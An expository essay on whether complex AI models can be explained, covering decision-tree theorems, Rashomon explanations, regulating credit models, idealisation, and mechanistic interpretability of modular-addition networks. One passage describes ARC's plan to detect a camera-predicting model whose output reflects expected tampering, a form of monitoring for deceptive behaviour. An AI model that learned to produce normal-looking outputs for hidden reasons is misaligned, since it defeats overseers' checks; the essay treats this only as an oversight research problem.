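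The proof starts from a much weaker goal, which is to beat a coin toss by a fixed amount, say by being right 60% of the time. Suppose that for every depth, there is a distribution on which no tree of that depth achieves this. Given any proposed guarantee, Bressan and colleagues mix a series of these hard distributions, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A tree with a low enough error on the whole mixture must also be right more than 60% of the time on a given part of it. They choose each part so that this takes a deeper tree than the guarantee allows. Every guarantee therefore fails on some mixture, and the concept is not interpretable.

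Now suppose some depth *d* does achieve 60% on every distribution. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that, for any finite set of inputs, there is a weighted mix of such trees in which trees with at least 60% of the weight give the right answer on each input. If we draw enough trees from this mix, their majority vote will be right on the whole set. Because the VC dimension is finite, some fixed number *r* of trees is enough, however many inputs the set contains. We can build one tree of depth at most *r* × *d* that carries out the vote by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. A large enough finite set of inputs can represent any distribution as accurately as we like, so this depth is enough for every error rate.

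A fixed depth can still be very large. For the general case, Bressan and colleagues give a depth of (*d*/2γ²) × ln(1/2ε), where γ is the margin over a coin toss and ε is the error rate. If trees of depth *d* = 3 are always right 60% of the time, an error rate of 1% could take up to about 590 questions. A tree that deep could have far too many leaves to write down. Even without the theorem, any system with a finite number of yes/no inputs can be matched by a tree of fixed depth, provided the questions can ask about each input. For example, a tree that asks about all ten inputs of the random table from the counting argument reproduces it exactly, with 1,024 leaves. The theorem is therefore little help in judging whether a person could read the explanation of a particular system.

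Depth also doesn't measure how long each question is. In another of Bressan and colleagues' examples, a tree must separate zero from the positive whole numbers, using only questions of the form "is it between 1 and *n*?" One question is always enough, but lower error rates need a larger *n*, so no single tree works for every error rate. The tree can also be different for each distribution. A tree fitted to this year's loan applicants might do badly on next year's, even if another tree of the same depth would do well.

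### When the mix of inputs changes

A *distribution shift* is a change in how often different inputs occur, compared with when a model or an explanation was tested. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a theorem about how such a shift affects an explanation's *loss*, a numerical penalty for wrong outputs. The theorem assumes that the explanation's average loss is within ε₀ of the true model's overall, but at least δ higher on some group of inputs *A*. If, after the shift, a fraction λ of inputs come from *A* and the rest from the original distribution, the explanation's average loss exceeds the true model's by at least λδ − ε₀.

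Suppose an explanation is wrong on 1% of inputs, while the true model is always right. If the inputs shift so that a fifth of them now come from that 1%, the theorem guarantees that the explanation will be wrong at least 19% of the time, and the actual figure is about 21%. We therefore can't use the average error measured before a shift to predict the average error after it unless we also know something about the worst case.

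The theorem only shows that the true model's loss changes by no more than λ times the largest possible loss. That bound is at least λδ, so the shift could harm the true model too, although Li describes it as unaffected. Real shifts don't have to make the inputs that an explanation gets wrong more common, but there is some reason to worry that they will. Fitting an explanation to minimise average error tends to leave its mistakes among rare inputs, which have the most room to become common.

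Li proposes building a set of explanations that are all close to the truth and all lead to good predictions. He calls this a *Rashomon Explanation*, after the *Rashomon set*, the models that fit some data almost equally well. To show how such explanations can disagree, he generated 10,000 credit scores from a simple formula with four inputs, trained five kinds of model on them, and applied SHAP, which divides responsibility for an output among the inputs. The importance of credit history ranged from 27.7 to 35.4 across the models, against a true value of 31.25. But for all five models, SHAP ranked recent credit inquiries first and credit history second, as the formula does. Only the bottom two inputs changed places, and their true values were nearly tied at 24 and 25. These differences may not be errors, because the models are not identical and the correct explanation of each could differ.

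Li's system, RashomonLLM, uses a language model to write explanations in words. The model writes rules about the data, makes predictions from them, and then rewrites them after receiving a sample of its errors. Li runs this cycle from many differently worded starting prompts and randomly hides a fifth of the inputs each time, so that the runs produce different rules. He tested the system on records of bank customers, transplant patients and users of a live-streaming service.

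| Task | Measure | RashomonLLM | Language model without explanations | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which bank customers leave | Accuracy | 92.1% | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| Event-free survival after a transplant | Root-mean-square error (lower is better) | 19.8 months | 21.3 months | 20.4 months |
| Which live streams users click on | Accuracy | 77.1% | 65.0% | 76.1% |

Predicting from written rules clearly helped the language model, especially on clicks. But Li calls an explanation faithful if it is close to the true pattern in the data, so his results are about building a readable model of the world, not about explaining an existing model. The language model that applies the rules is also complex, so the rules only partly determine each prediction.

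On the bank data, the number of explanations made little difference in the range Li tested. Accuracy was 91.8% with ten, 92.1% with fifty and 92.0% with two hundred. Li also merges the set at the end by keeping the claims that appear in more than half of the explanations. He acknowledges that his own theorem applies to the result, since it is a single explanation, but replies that the group of inputs on which it fails should shrink as the set grows. Whether it does depends on how the errors overlap. If three explanations are each wrong on a different tenth of the inputs, the majority is right everywhere, but if they are all wrong on the same tenth, voting does not help. Bressan and colleagues' proof guarantees that most of the weight is right on every input, whereas Li's explanations all come from one language model and one dataset and could easily share mistakes. If the explanations stay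 separate, a user can treat disagreement between them as a reason to check what the system actually does, though this gives no warning of an error that they all share.

### Regulating a model from a partial explanation

A regulator that cannot understand lenders' models could ban complex ones. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares such a ban with a rule that allows any model but restricts a simple summary of it. In the paper's theory, the lender wants to predict repayment as accurately as possible. The regulator has a different ideal model, for example because it also wants smaller differences between racial groups. It sees only a partial explanation of the lender's model, a least-squares regression of the model's outputs on a few variables, and can require the regression's coefficients to have certain values.

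The lender's best response is to use the coefficients the regulator wants and leave the rest of its own ideal model unchanged. The result differs from the regulator's ideal only by the part of their disagreement that the regression does not capture. Under a ban, the regulator can dictate a simple model, but it loses every part of its ideal model that is not simple. Blattner and colleagues prove that the partial explanation is better for the regulator exactly when the disagreement is easier to summarise than the regulator's ideal model. This condition does not depend on how faithful the explanation is to the lender's model as a whole. If the two sides agree on how likely each borrower is to repay and differ only in which borrowers they care about most, a fully flexible model suits them both without any restrictions.

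This also determines which variables the regulator should look at. An *agnostic* explanation uses the variables that best summarise the model's predictions overall. A *targeted* explanation uses those that best predict where the two sides disagree. If the regulator wants to reduce racial gaps, these are the variables most closely related to race, even if others matter more for predicting repayment.

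Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 American credit files with 518 variables. The complex models were boosted trees, which add together the predictions of many small decision trees. The simple models and the explanations used five variables each. The team assumed that the lender approves anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%, and measured the gap in approval rates between non-minority and minority applicants.

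| Lender's model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restrictions | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, agnostic explanation | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The complex model under a targeted explanation was more accurate than the simple model and almost closed the approval gap. A summary based on five of the 518 variables was therefore enough for this purpose, although it left out much of the model. But the gap nearly disappeared only at the 85% cutoff. The groups' average predicted repayment probabilities still differed by about four percentage points, so a lender with another cutoff might have a larger approval gap.

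In a second test, the regulator cared only about prediction error in a recession, and the lender gave recession error a 20% weight. The targeted explanation reduced the recession error to 0.156, compared with 0.175 for the regulator's preferred simple model. With the lender's weights, the errors were about 0.131 and 0.142, so both sides gained. But a simple model chosen by the lender would have had an error of 0.123 with those weights. This contradicts Blattner and colleagues' claim that both sides prefer the regulated complex models to any simple one.

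The theory assumes that the regulator knows the distribution of borrowers and the lender's goal, and therefore where to look for disagreement. It also assumes that the lender uses the unexplained part of its model only to predict repayment. A lender that wanted to discriminate against a group could hide the discrimination in that part if the regression variables did not pick it up. And because the regression describes average behaviour, a model could satisfy the regulator's requirements and still treat a few applicants very badly.

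## Whether an explanation must be complete, and who has to understand it

The regulator in Blattner and colleagues' study needed only five of 518 variables, but a useful summary of a model does not necessarily explain it. Under Premise 1, an explanation must give the correct output on every input, but scientists rarely hold their own explanations to that standard. They leave out most of what they know about a system and often include statements they know to be false.

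### Falsehoods that do no harm

Philosophers of science call a deliberate distortion in a model an *idealisation*. The example in *SIDEs* (2024) is the ideal gas law, which ignores the interactions between gas particles. Another treats the Earth as a point with mass but no size.

Suppose we want to explain why a year lasts about 365 days. We can treat the Earth as a point moving in a circle of radius *r* around a stationary Sun. The Sun's gravity accelerates the Earth at *GM*/*r*², where *M* is the Sun's mass and *G* is the gravitational constant. Anything that goes round this circle once in time *T* accelerates towards the centre at 4π²*r*/*T*². Setting the two accelerations equal gives *T* = 2π√(*r*³/*GM*). With a radius of 149.6 million kilometres, *T* is about 31.6 million seconds, or 365 days.

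The Earth is not actually a point, its orbit is slightly oval, the other planets pull on it and the Sun moves. Correcting these errors barely changes the answer. For example, letting the Sun move in response to the Earth's pull shortens the calculated year by less than a minute. Yet the model would do terribly on any test of fidelity to the Earth as a whole, since it has no weather, oceans or continents.

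The usual justification for such models is that they distort only "details that do not matter to the explanatory target", in the words of the philosopher Michael Strevens, quoted in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*. The Earth's size does not matter to the length of the year, so a model can treat the Earth as a point and still explain that length. But size does matter to the tides, which happen because the Moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side. A point has no near or far side, so the same model cannot explain the tides.

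Elgin, in *Models in Scientific Understanding*, calls idealised models "felicitous falsehoods" and claims that even an omniscient God would do well to use them to understand the patterns in fluid dynamics or population biology. If she is right, simplification doesn't only help limited minds. Someone who knew the position of every molecule in a river would still need a coarser model to see that the water forms eddies, and someone who knew every weight in a neural network may need one to see the patterns in what the network does. *Idealization and Explainable AI* cites the philosopher Angela Potochnik on the benefits of idealisation, which include leaving out unimportant information and making particular causal patterns stand out. Critics reply that the false parts of a model are merely convenient and that all the understanding comes from the true parts, but they can still agree that an explanation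 may leave a great deal out.

This undermines premise 1, but only when someone has a specific question. We can tell which facts about the Earth are irrelevant to the length of the year, but not which are irrelevant to "explaining the Earth". On this view, people explain particular things about a system, never the system as such. Answering every possible question about a network would require a great many idealised models, which together could be as large as the network.

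It can also be hard to know what is safe to ignore. Astronomers can put the Earth's size back into the calculation and check that the answer stays the same, but *Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that many of the best scientific models do not divide neatly into accurate parts that explain the result and false parts that are harmless. For instance, when biologists assume an infinite population, they remove chance from inheritance, and this affects all the equations that follow. Neural networks present a similar problem because one weight can affect many kinds of output. An explanation that ignores that weight may work for one question and fail for the next.

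*Idealization and Explainable AI* defends surrogate models as idealisations that can help people understand the original "when things go well". *SIDEs* proposes to test whether they have by asking whether a method's distortions could be part of a successful idealisation or are merely deceptive. Leading methods that score the importance of inputs fail this test, and so do those that look for a change in the input that would have reversed a decision. *SIDEs* objects that nobody has shown these particular distortions to be harmless. Its analysis is qualitative and includes suggested repairs.

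### Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such decisions call for simple models instead of explanations of complex ones. An explanation of a *black box*, a model too complicated or too secret for people to inspect, can never be completely faithful, in her view. If it were, she writes, it "would equal the original model", and nobody would need the original.

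Whether this is true depends on what "equal" means. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) refers to equal predictions, and in that sense a perfect explanation can still be much simpler than the original. For example, the rule "each figure is twice the one beside it" can reproduce the last column of a million-row spreadsheet exactly. Rudin would say, correctly, that we can now throw the spreadsheet away. This shows that a perfect explanation makes the black box redundant, but it doesn't show that every explanation is wrong. To conclude that, she would have to assume premise 3, that the black box has no simpler equivalent.

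She also argues that if an explanation disagrees with the black box on a tenth of cases, people can trust neither. This is a real problem when nobody knows which tenth it is. But if the explanation is wrong only in known conditions, such as fog in the self-driving car example, people can rely on it everywhere else. A poor explanation also isn't evidence that the black box makes bad predictions, and developers can test those predictions separately.

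Rudin's most persuasive example is an explanation that matches a model's outputs for the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are both correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can match the scores of one that uses only age and criminal history. She thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race except through those correlations.

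For example, suppose a model predicts a new arrest for anyone with more than three past arrests, and 90% of group A and 10% of group B have more than three. If the groups are the same size, the rule "predict a new arrest for members of group A" agrees with the model 90% of the time. If everyone in group A and nobody in group B had more than three past arrests, the rule would agree every time. Yet changing a person's group but not their arrest record would never change the model's prediction.

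Rudin suggests calling such rules "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That would be a sensible change, but the rule's fault is that it names the wrong factor, not that it is incomplete. It cites the group, which doesn't affect the model's predictions, and omits the arrest record, which does. An analyst could discover this by changing the two one at a time, without a full account of the model.

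Researchers can partly measure how much people lose by relying on an incomplete explanation. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns explanations into predictors and compares them with the black box by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The black box had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. The predictors built from explanations lost little of the black box's performance on the datasets in the study. However, the paper concedes that an explanation that scattered its information across forty inputs would also score well but be useless to a practitioner. The test measures how much information an explanation contains, which may be more than a person can get out of it.

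### Safety and the whole system

Another argument for completeness is based on safety. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that explaining decisions one at a time cannot show how a system will behave in new situations, and that there are too many possible inputs to test them all. They conclude that safety requires understanding how the system works as a whole.

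Their example is CLIP, a network trained to match images with the text that accompanies them online. CLIP classified an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. An explanation that highlighted the label as important would not have shown why the network relied on it. Researchers who studied the inside of CLIP found units that responded both to pictures of a thing and to text about it, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. A similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner could be dangerous.

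But the researchers did not have to explain all of CLIP to find those units. The example shows that looking inside a network can reveal something ordinary testing misses, but not that safety requires explaining the whole network. Such a requirement is more plausible when someone wants to know that a system has *no* dangerous weaknesses, because explaining one weakness in the scanner does not rule out another in a part of the network nobody has examined.

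Even then, Kästner and Crook do not ask for everything that premise 1 requires. They define a "holistic" explanation as one that captures how all of a network's working parts fit together, and they accept that it need not describe individual parameters. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, more than 50,000 parameters in the early layers work together to detect curves. Researchers described the method in a few sentences, then built a curve detector with the same structure by setting the weights by hand. It responded to images in much the same way as the original. This is good evidence that they had found the right method, but it is far from a holistic explanation of the network, since the research Kästner and Crook describe made sense of only the first five layers.

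### Explaining a network without understanding it

Both sides so far have assumed that an explanation should help somebody understand. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) separate explanation from understanding. They apply each of four established accounts of scientific explanation to an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density. When a hospital tested it in the clinic, the network agreed with experts on 90% of cases across four categories.

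| Account | What an explanation needs | For the mammogram network |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | A valid deduction that uses at least one law | Calculate the category from the image and all the weights |
| Inductive-statistical | A statistical law that gives the outcome a probability | Use the training procedure and data to account for the network's accuracy |
| Causal-mechanical | The causal processes and interactions behind the outcome | Follow the signals from the image through the layers |
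| New mechanist | The parts and activities that regularly produce the outcome | Describe the units and layers and what they do |

Erasmus and colleagues argue that an explanation remains an explanation however complex it is. For example, a deduction with a billion steps is still a deduction. Complexity does make an explanation harder to understand, but understanding also depends on the person, since an engineer may follow an explanation that a radiologist cannot.

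They use *interpretation* to mean turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand, sometimes by approximating the original or restricting it to fewer cases. If a network has learned to remove the minus sign from negative numbers and leave other numbers alone, "the output equals the input" is an interpretation that works only for inputs that aren't negative. Other interpretations make an explanation clearer without making it less accurate or much shorter, such as replacing an undefined symbol *v* with "radiologically white tissue". Simplifying is therefore not the only way to make an explanation easier to understand.

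If we accept this vocabulary, the conclusion that no one can explain a very complex network is false, because its weights and input already explain every output. Erasmus and colleagues admit that this allows many unsatisfying explanations. Steve, for example, would get an explanation from the bank but understand no more than before. The original worry then becomes the claim that no one can *understand* a very complex network, and that claim depends on premise 2.

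### Matching the steps as well as the outputs

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter standard for researchers who study a network's internal parts. In their definition, a mechanistic explanation must be:

- *model-level*, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the software around it;
- *ontic*, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network;
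- *causal-mechanistic*, meaning that it follows the process from cause to effect without gaps;
- *falsifiable*, meaning that evidence could show it to be wrong.

The ontic condition conflicts with Elgin's view. A useful fiction about a network may help someone predict what it will do, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi would not count it as a mechanistic explanation.

They also distinguish *behavioural faithfulness*, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the network, from *explanatory faithfulness*, which requires the same intermediate steps. For each layer *i*, the explanation must specify what the activations **s**ᵢ should be, and it is faithful to the extent that these are close to the network's real activations **x**ᵢ on the chosen inputs. Craven and Shavlik's decision trees would fail this test, and so would the rule about group A.

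An explanation that matched every activation exactly on every input would do everything the network does, so it would be close to Rudin's idea of an explanation that equals the original. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this by treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. They endorse a saying that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and add that people must also choose how to measure precision. Guaranteeing the safety of a critical system requires a closer match than roughly steering a model. Their definition is therefore stricter than premise 1 because it covers the internal steps, but looser because it allows an imperfect match.

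The model-level condition also leaves a gap, because an account of one network, however faithful, may not explain what the AI system containing it does. People mostly use systems in which other software selects the network's outputs, connects it to tools or combines it with other networks.

Understanding a network also doesn't guarantee that people will learn about the world from it. On one view, the main obstacle is a weak connection between the model and the world rather than the model's opacity. A highly simplified model can teach us a lot if its distortions are harmless, while a transparent one can mislead, like the pneumonia model in Lipton's asthma example. But Kästner and Crook report that philosophers usually blame the inscrutable structure of networks, and expect mechanistic research to help. The asthma example supports both views. The pattern was misleading, but doctors could check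 it against what they knew about treatment only because someone could read the model.

### Understanding spread across specialists

According to premise 2, people can use only short models. This is plausible for one person, but much of what we call scientific understanding belongs to groups. Probably no single physicist could justify every step from the raw data of a particle collider to the existence of the Higgs boson. Some specialists understand the detectors, others the software that selects collisions, the statistics or the theory, and each relies on the others' results. A list of the particle's mass, charge, spin and decays fits in a few pages, but the full case for its existence is much longer. People outside physics accept that case partly on authority, partly because they can check some of what physicists say, and partly because technology based on physics works.

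A group could read more of a network than one person could. At the reading speed Suzuki and Wang use, one person would take seven years to read the 28 billion bits of a small language model, and a thousand people would take less than three days. But splitting the network into a thousand portions creates 499,500 pairs of portions that might interact. Physicists can divide their work because a theorist needs only a few results from the detector team. As Kästner and Crook say, how easily networks can be divided this way is a matter of degree that only research can settle. They are hopeful because the same patterns recur in many places within a network, so researchers do not have to work out each occurrence from scratch.

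Kästner and Crook also observe that the public often trusts technology because it believes someone understands it deeply. In physics, someone usually does understand each part of an explanation, even though nobody understands the whole. A large neural network may have parts that no one understands. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss the philosopher Edmund Husserl's concern that specialisation leaves no one with a unified understanding of science. They suggest that AI could take this further, until no person understands the latest advances in even a single discipline.

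More people would not help if a network relied on ideas that no human could grasp, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call *alien concepts*. They conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. They think the success of mechanistic interpretability depends on this conjecture, but they offer no argument for it. Kästner and Crook are more confident, because scientists have often invented new concepts to describe unfamiliar systems. That record is encouraging, but it includes only the cases in which people succeeded.

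### Explanations that only machines can read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit organisation, has proposed explanations that no human would need to read. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an explanation can be as large as the model it explains. GPT-3, a language model, has 175 billion parameters, so an explanation of one of its behaviours might also have up to 175 billion. One program would search for the explanation, and another would verify it.

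ARC's main example is a model that predicts what a security camera will show. The model often predicts a smiling human face, usually because it expects a person to be standing there. But it might also predict a face because it expects someone to tamper with the camera. The two predictions look the same, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish them. ARC plans to define precisely what counts as an explanation, find one for the model's usual face predictions, and check whether a new face prediction has the same explanation. If it does not, the model is predicting a face for an unusual reason.

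The plan depends on finding such explanations with a reasonable amount of computation. ARC's simplest hope is that an explanation is no larger than the model, so that a computer could search for both at once. In a random search, finding the explanation would then take no longer than finding the model. ARC acknowledges a counterexample from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules about their neighbours. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to describe, but explaining a correlation between cells might require describing a pattern of 250 cells, which takes more bits than the rules.

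ARC's response is to search for patterns in a different way. One such pattern is the glider, a small arrangement of cells that travels across the grid. Gliders can cause a large correlation only if they often arise by chance, so a search with as much computing power as the simulation should find them too. This works for gliders, but ARC had no strong argument that it works for every model, nor a convincing case in which it fails. The post also doesn't finish defining an explanation, and a program can't verify one without a definition.

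Such an explanation would give a person a benefit similar to the one mathematicians get from a computer-checked proof. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Erasmus and colleagues cite Georges Gonthier's proof of it as an example of reasoning too long for anyone to hold in mind, but a mathematician who trusts the checking program can still rely on the theorem. ARC's explanations would offer less certainty because they would be probabilistic arguments, not proofs, but a security guard could use the result in the same way. The guard would need to know what the alarm means and why the checking program deserves trust, both of which could be short enough to learn.

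This gets around premise 2 because people need to understand the checker instead of the explanation. It works best for yes-or-no questions that someone has thought to ask in advance. If the alarm goes off, the guard learns that this face prediction has an unusual cause, but not what the cause is. Steve could find out that the bank's software set his limit in the usual way, but he still would not know how to raise it.

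## Systems that are simpler than they look

In its plan, ARC accepts that some explanations will be too long for anyone to read. A more hopeful possibility is that some very large systems are degenerate, with short descriptions that nobody has found yet. A system *f* that takes up *N* bits as written, for example as a file of weights, is degenerate when its Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*f*) is much smaller than *N*.

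The word "much" matters because almost every network file can be shortened a little. Listing the units of a layer in a different order doesn't change the output, so a layer of 512 units has 512! equivalent files, and a description that ignored the order would save about 3,900 bits. In a network with 226,000 weights of 32 bits each, that is 0.05% of the total. Even a much shorter description may be too long to help people. A one-terabyte network compressed a thousandfold would still be 8 billion bits long, and would take two years to read non-stop at the speed Suzuki and Wang use.

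Degenerate functions are extremely rare among all possible functions, as the counting argument showed for random tables. But training doesn't pick a function at random. The training examples usually follow some pattern, and training can only reach functions that a series of small adjustments to the weights can produce. We need experiments to find out how often it ends at a function with a short description.

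### Compressed networks

Engineers often shrink trained networks so that they need less memory and computing power to run. *Pruning* deletes weights or units that contribute little to the output, *distillation* trains a small network to reproduce a large one's outputs, and *quantisation* stores each weight in fewer bits. All three can save a lot of space with little loss of accuracy. Even Hendrycks and Hiscott, in their sceptical commentary *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), note that models often keep most of their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers.

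Many networks are therefore larger than their behaviour requires. But a compressed network usually differs from the original on some inputs, so it is only a short description of a similar function. An exact description would also need a list of the exceptions, which could be long.

A smaller network isn't necessarily easier to understand either, because it is still a list of unlabelled numbers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) examines small networks whose weights can take only two or three values. On an arithmetic task, they learned much the same method as networks with ordinary weights, but they were no easier to interpret. They even seemed harder, because the coarse weights added noise to the patterns that researchers look for. Explaining a network requires finding out what its numbers do, and the best-known example involves the same arithmetic task.

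### How a network learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on *modular addition*, the kind of addition used on a clock face. The network is given two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 20, the sum is 120, so the answer is 7.

The network has roughly 226,000 weights. An *embedding* turns each input number into a list of 128 numbers. *Attention heads*, which control how much each position in the input contributes to the result, then combine the two lists. A layer of 512 units processes the combination, and the output weights score each of the 113 possible answers. The network's answer is the one with the highest score.

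According to Nanda and colleagues, the network does the addition by rotating around a circle. It uses waves with frequencies *w* = 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number:

1. The embedding represents the inputs *a* and *b* by cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*), which places each number at an angle on a circle.
2. The attention heads and the 512 units combine these to get cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
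3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*).
4. The network adds up these cosines for five values of *k*, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

If *c* is correct, *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113. Every wave has then gone through a whole number of turns, so every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer, the waves are out of step and partly cancel. These are the cosines for the inputs 100 and 20 if all five waves have equal weight:

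| Possible answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The third row shows why one wave is not enough. With only the *k* = 14 wave, the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer. With all five waves, no wrong answer scores more than 2.59.

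Nanda and colleagues tested this account by fitting a weighted sum of the five cosines to the network's roughly 1.4 million scores, one for each possible answer to each pair of inputs. The sum explained 95% of the variation. They also found that 433 of the 512 units closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

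They also removed frequencies from the scores. Removing any of the five made the loss much worse, whereas removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions in the units' activations that carry the five sines and cosines, the network did worse than it would by giving every answer the same probability. This is much stronger evidence than a good match between outputs, because the account correctly predicted the effects of changes inside the network.

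The network is a clear degenerate case if we count only its final answers. "Add the numbers and take the remainder" describes them almost perfectly, since accuracy on new pairs is close to 100%. The researchers set the task, so they had that description before they looked at the weights. They discovered the method the network uses to get those answers. Nobody has given a short exact description of the network's scores, and the 5% of variation that the cosines leave out could take many bits to specify.

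### From memorising to a rule

The network memorised answers before it learned this method. Nanda and colleagues trained it on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs. It had plenty of room to memorise them, since a random table of all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits and the weights take up more than seven million. For thousands of passes through the training data, the network was right on the training pairs and usually wrong on the rest. After around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the other pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

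The change inside the network was more gradual. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well it did with only the five frequencies and without them. The network mainly memorised for the first 1,400 passes. From then until pass 9,400, the circular method developed while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. By pass 14,000, training had removed most of what the network had memorised.

The main cause seems to be *weight decay*, which pulls every weight towards zero during training. The circular method solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. With less weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without weight decay or a similar penalty, it did not happen on this task.

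This supports the idea that training can favour simple functions, but only when a simple rule exists and something in the training penalises memorising more than using the rule. If the 12,769 answers had been random, there would have been no rule to find, even with weight decay.

### Several methods for one task

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Some used the circular method, which the researchers call the Clock. Others, including one with fixed, equal attention weights, used another method, the Pizza.

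A Pizza network also places its inputs on a circle, but then finds their midpoint. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line through the centre from the 2 to the 8. Each sum has its own line, so the network can identify the sum from the line the midpoint falls on. This requires only averaging and something like an absolute value, which is easier for a network with fixed attention than the multiplication the Clock needs.

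Unlike the Clock, the Pizza fails when the inputs are directly opposite each other, like 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock whatever their sum. The researchers' Pizza network showed this weakness when it used one circle. It got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between the inputs. With three circles of different frequencies, which compensated for each other's failures, it got 91.4% right. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Some other networks used neither method and arranged their inputs along lines or more complicated curves.

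The task therefore has one short description, but a network can carry it out in several ways. Someone who had studied only the Clock algorithm would be wrong about how a Pizza network works internally, even though the two give nearly the same answers.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two methods are versions of a more general one. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder allows a set of numbers, and 10 is the only number in both sets. In the networks, each frequency similarly makes a set of answers more likely, and the correct answer is the one that is in every set. These sets are only approximate,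 because a prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by.

McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" therefore depends on how detailed the description is. A short, general description can cover thousands of networks, but explaining how one of them computes its waves takes more detail.

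They also argue that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of *n*, the number being divided by, and they found this growth in trained networks. Suppose we pick frequencies at random and want every wrong answer to score less than half as much as the correct one. By a standard probability bound, the chance of success is at least nine in ten with 24 frequencies for *n* = 113, and with 58 for a prime near a million, although the table of answers grows from 12,769 entries to about a trillion. A trained network can use even fewer, since the five in Nanda and colleagues' network come close to the same margin.

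### Looking for structure with the wrong tools

Networks that do multiplication with remainders once seemed much harder to interpret than those that do addition. When researchers broke down the networks' weights into waves, as they had for addition, they found almost every frequency instead of a handful. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the extra frequencies to the analysis, not the network.

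Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3. For example, 3⁴ is 81 and 3⁸ leaves remainder 7. To multiply 81 by 7, we can add the exponents to get 3¹², which leaves remainder 2, so the product is 2. The exponent of a number is its *discrete logarithm*. If we list the numbers by exponent instead of by size, the network's weights are made up of only a few waves. The network multiplies by adding exponents, much as people once did with tables of logarithms.

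A network can therefore seem to have no short description just because researchers listed its inputs in an unhelpful order. No general method can rule this out, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. In this case, mathematicians had studied multiplication with remainders for centuries and knew which order to try. Nobody has an equivalent theory for a network that writes essays.

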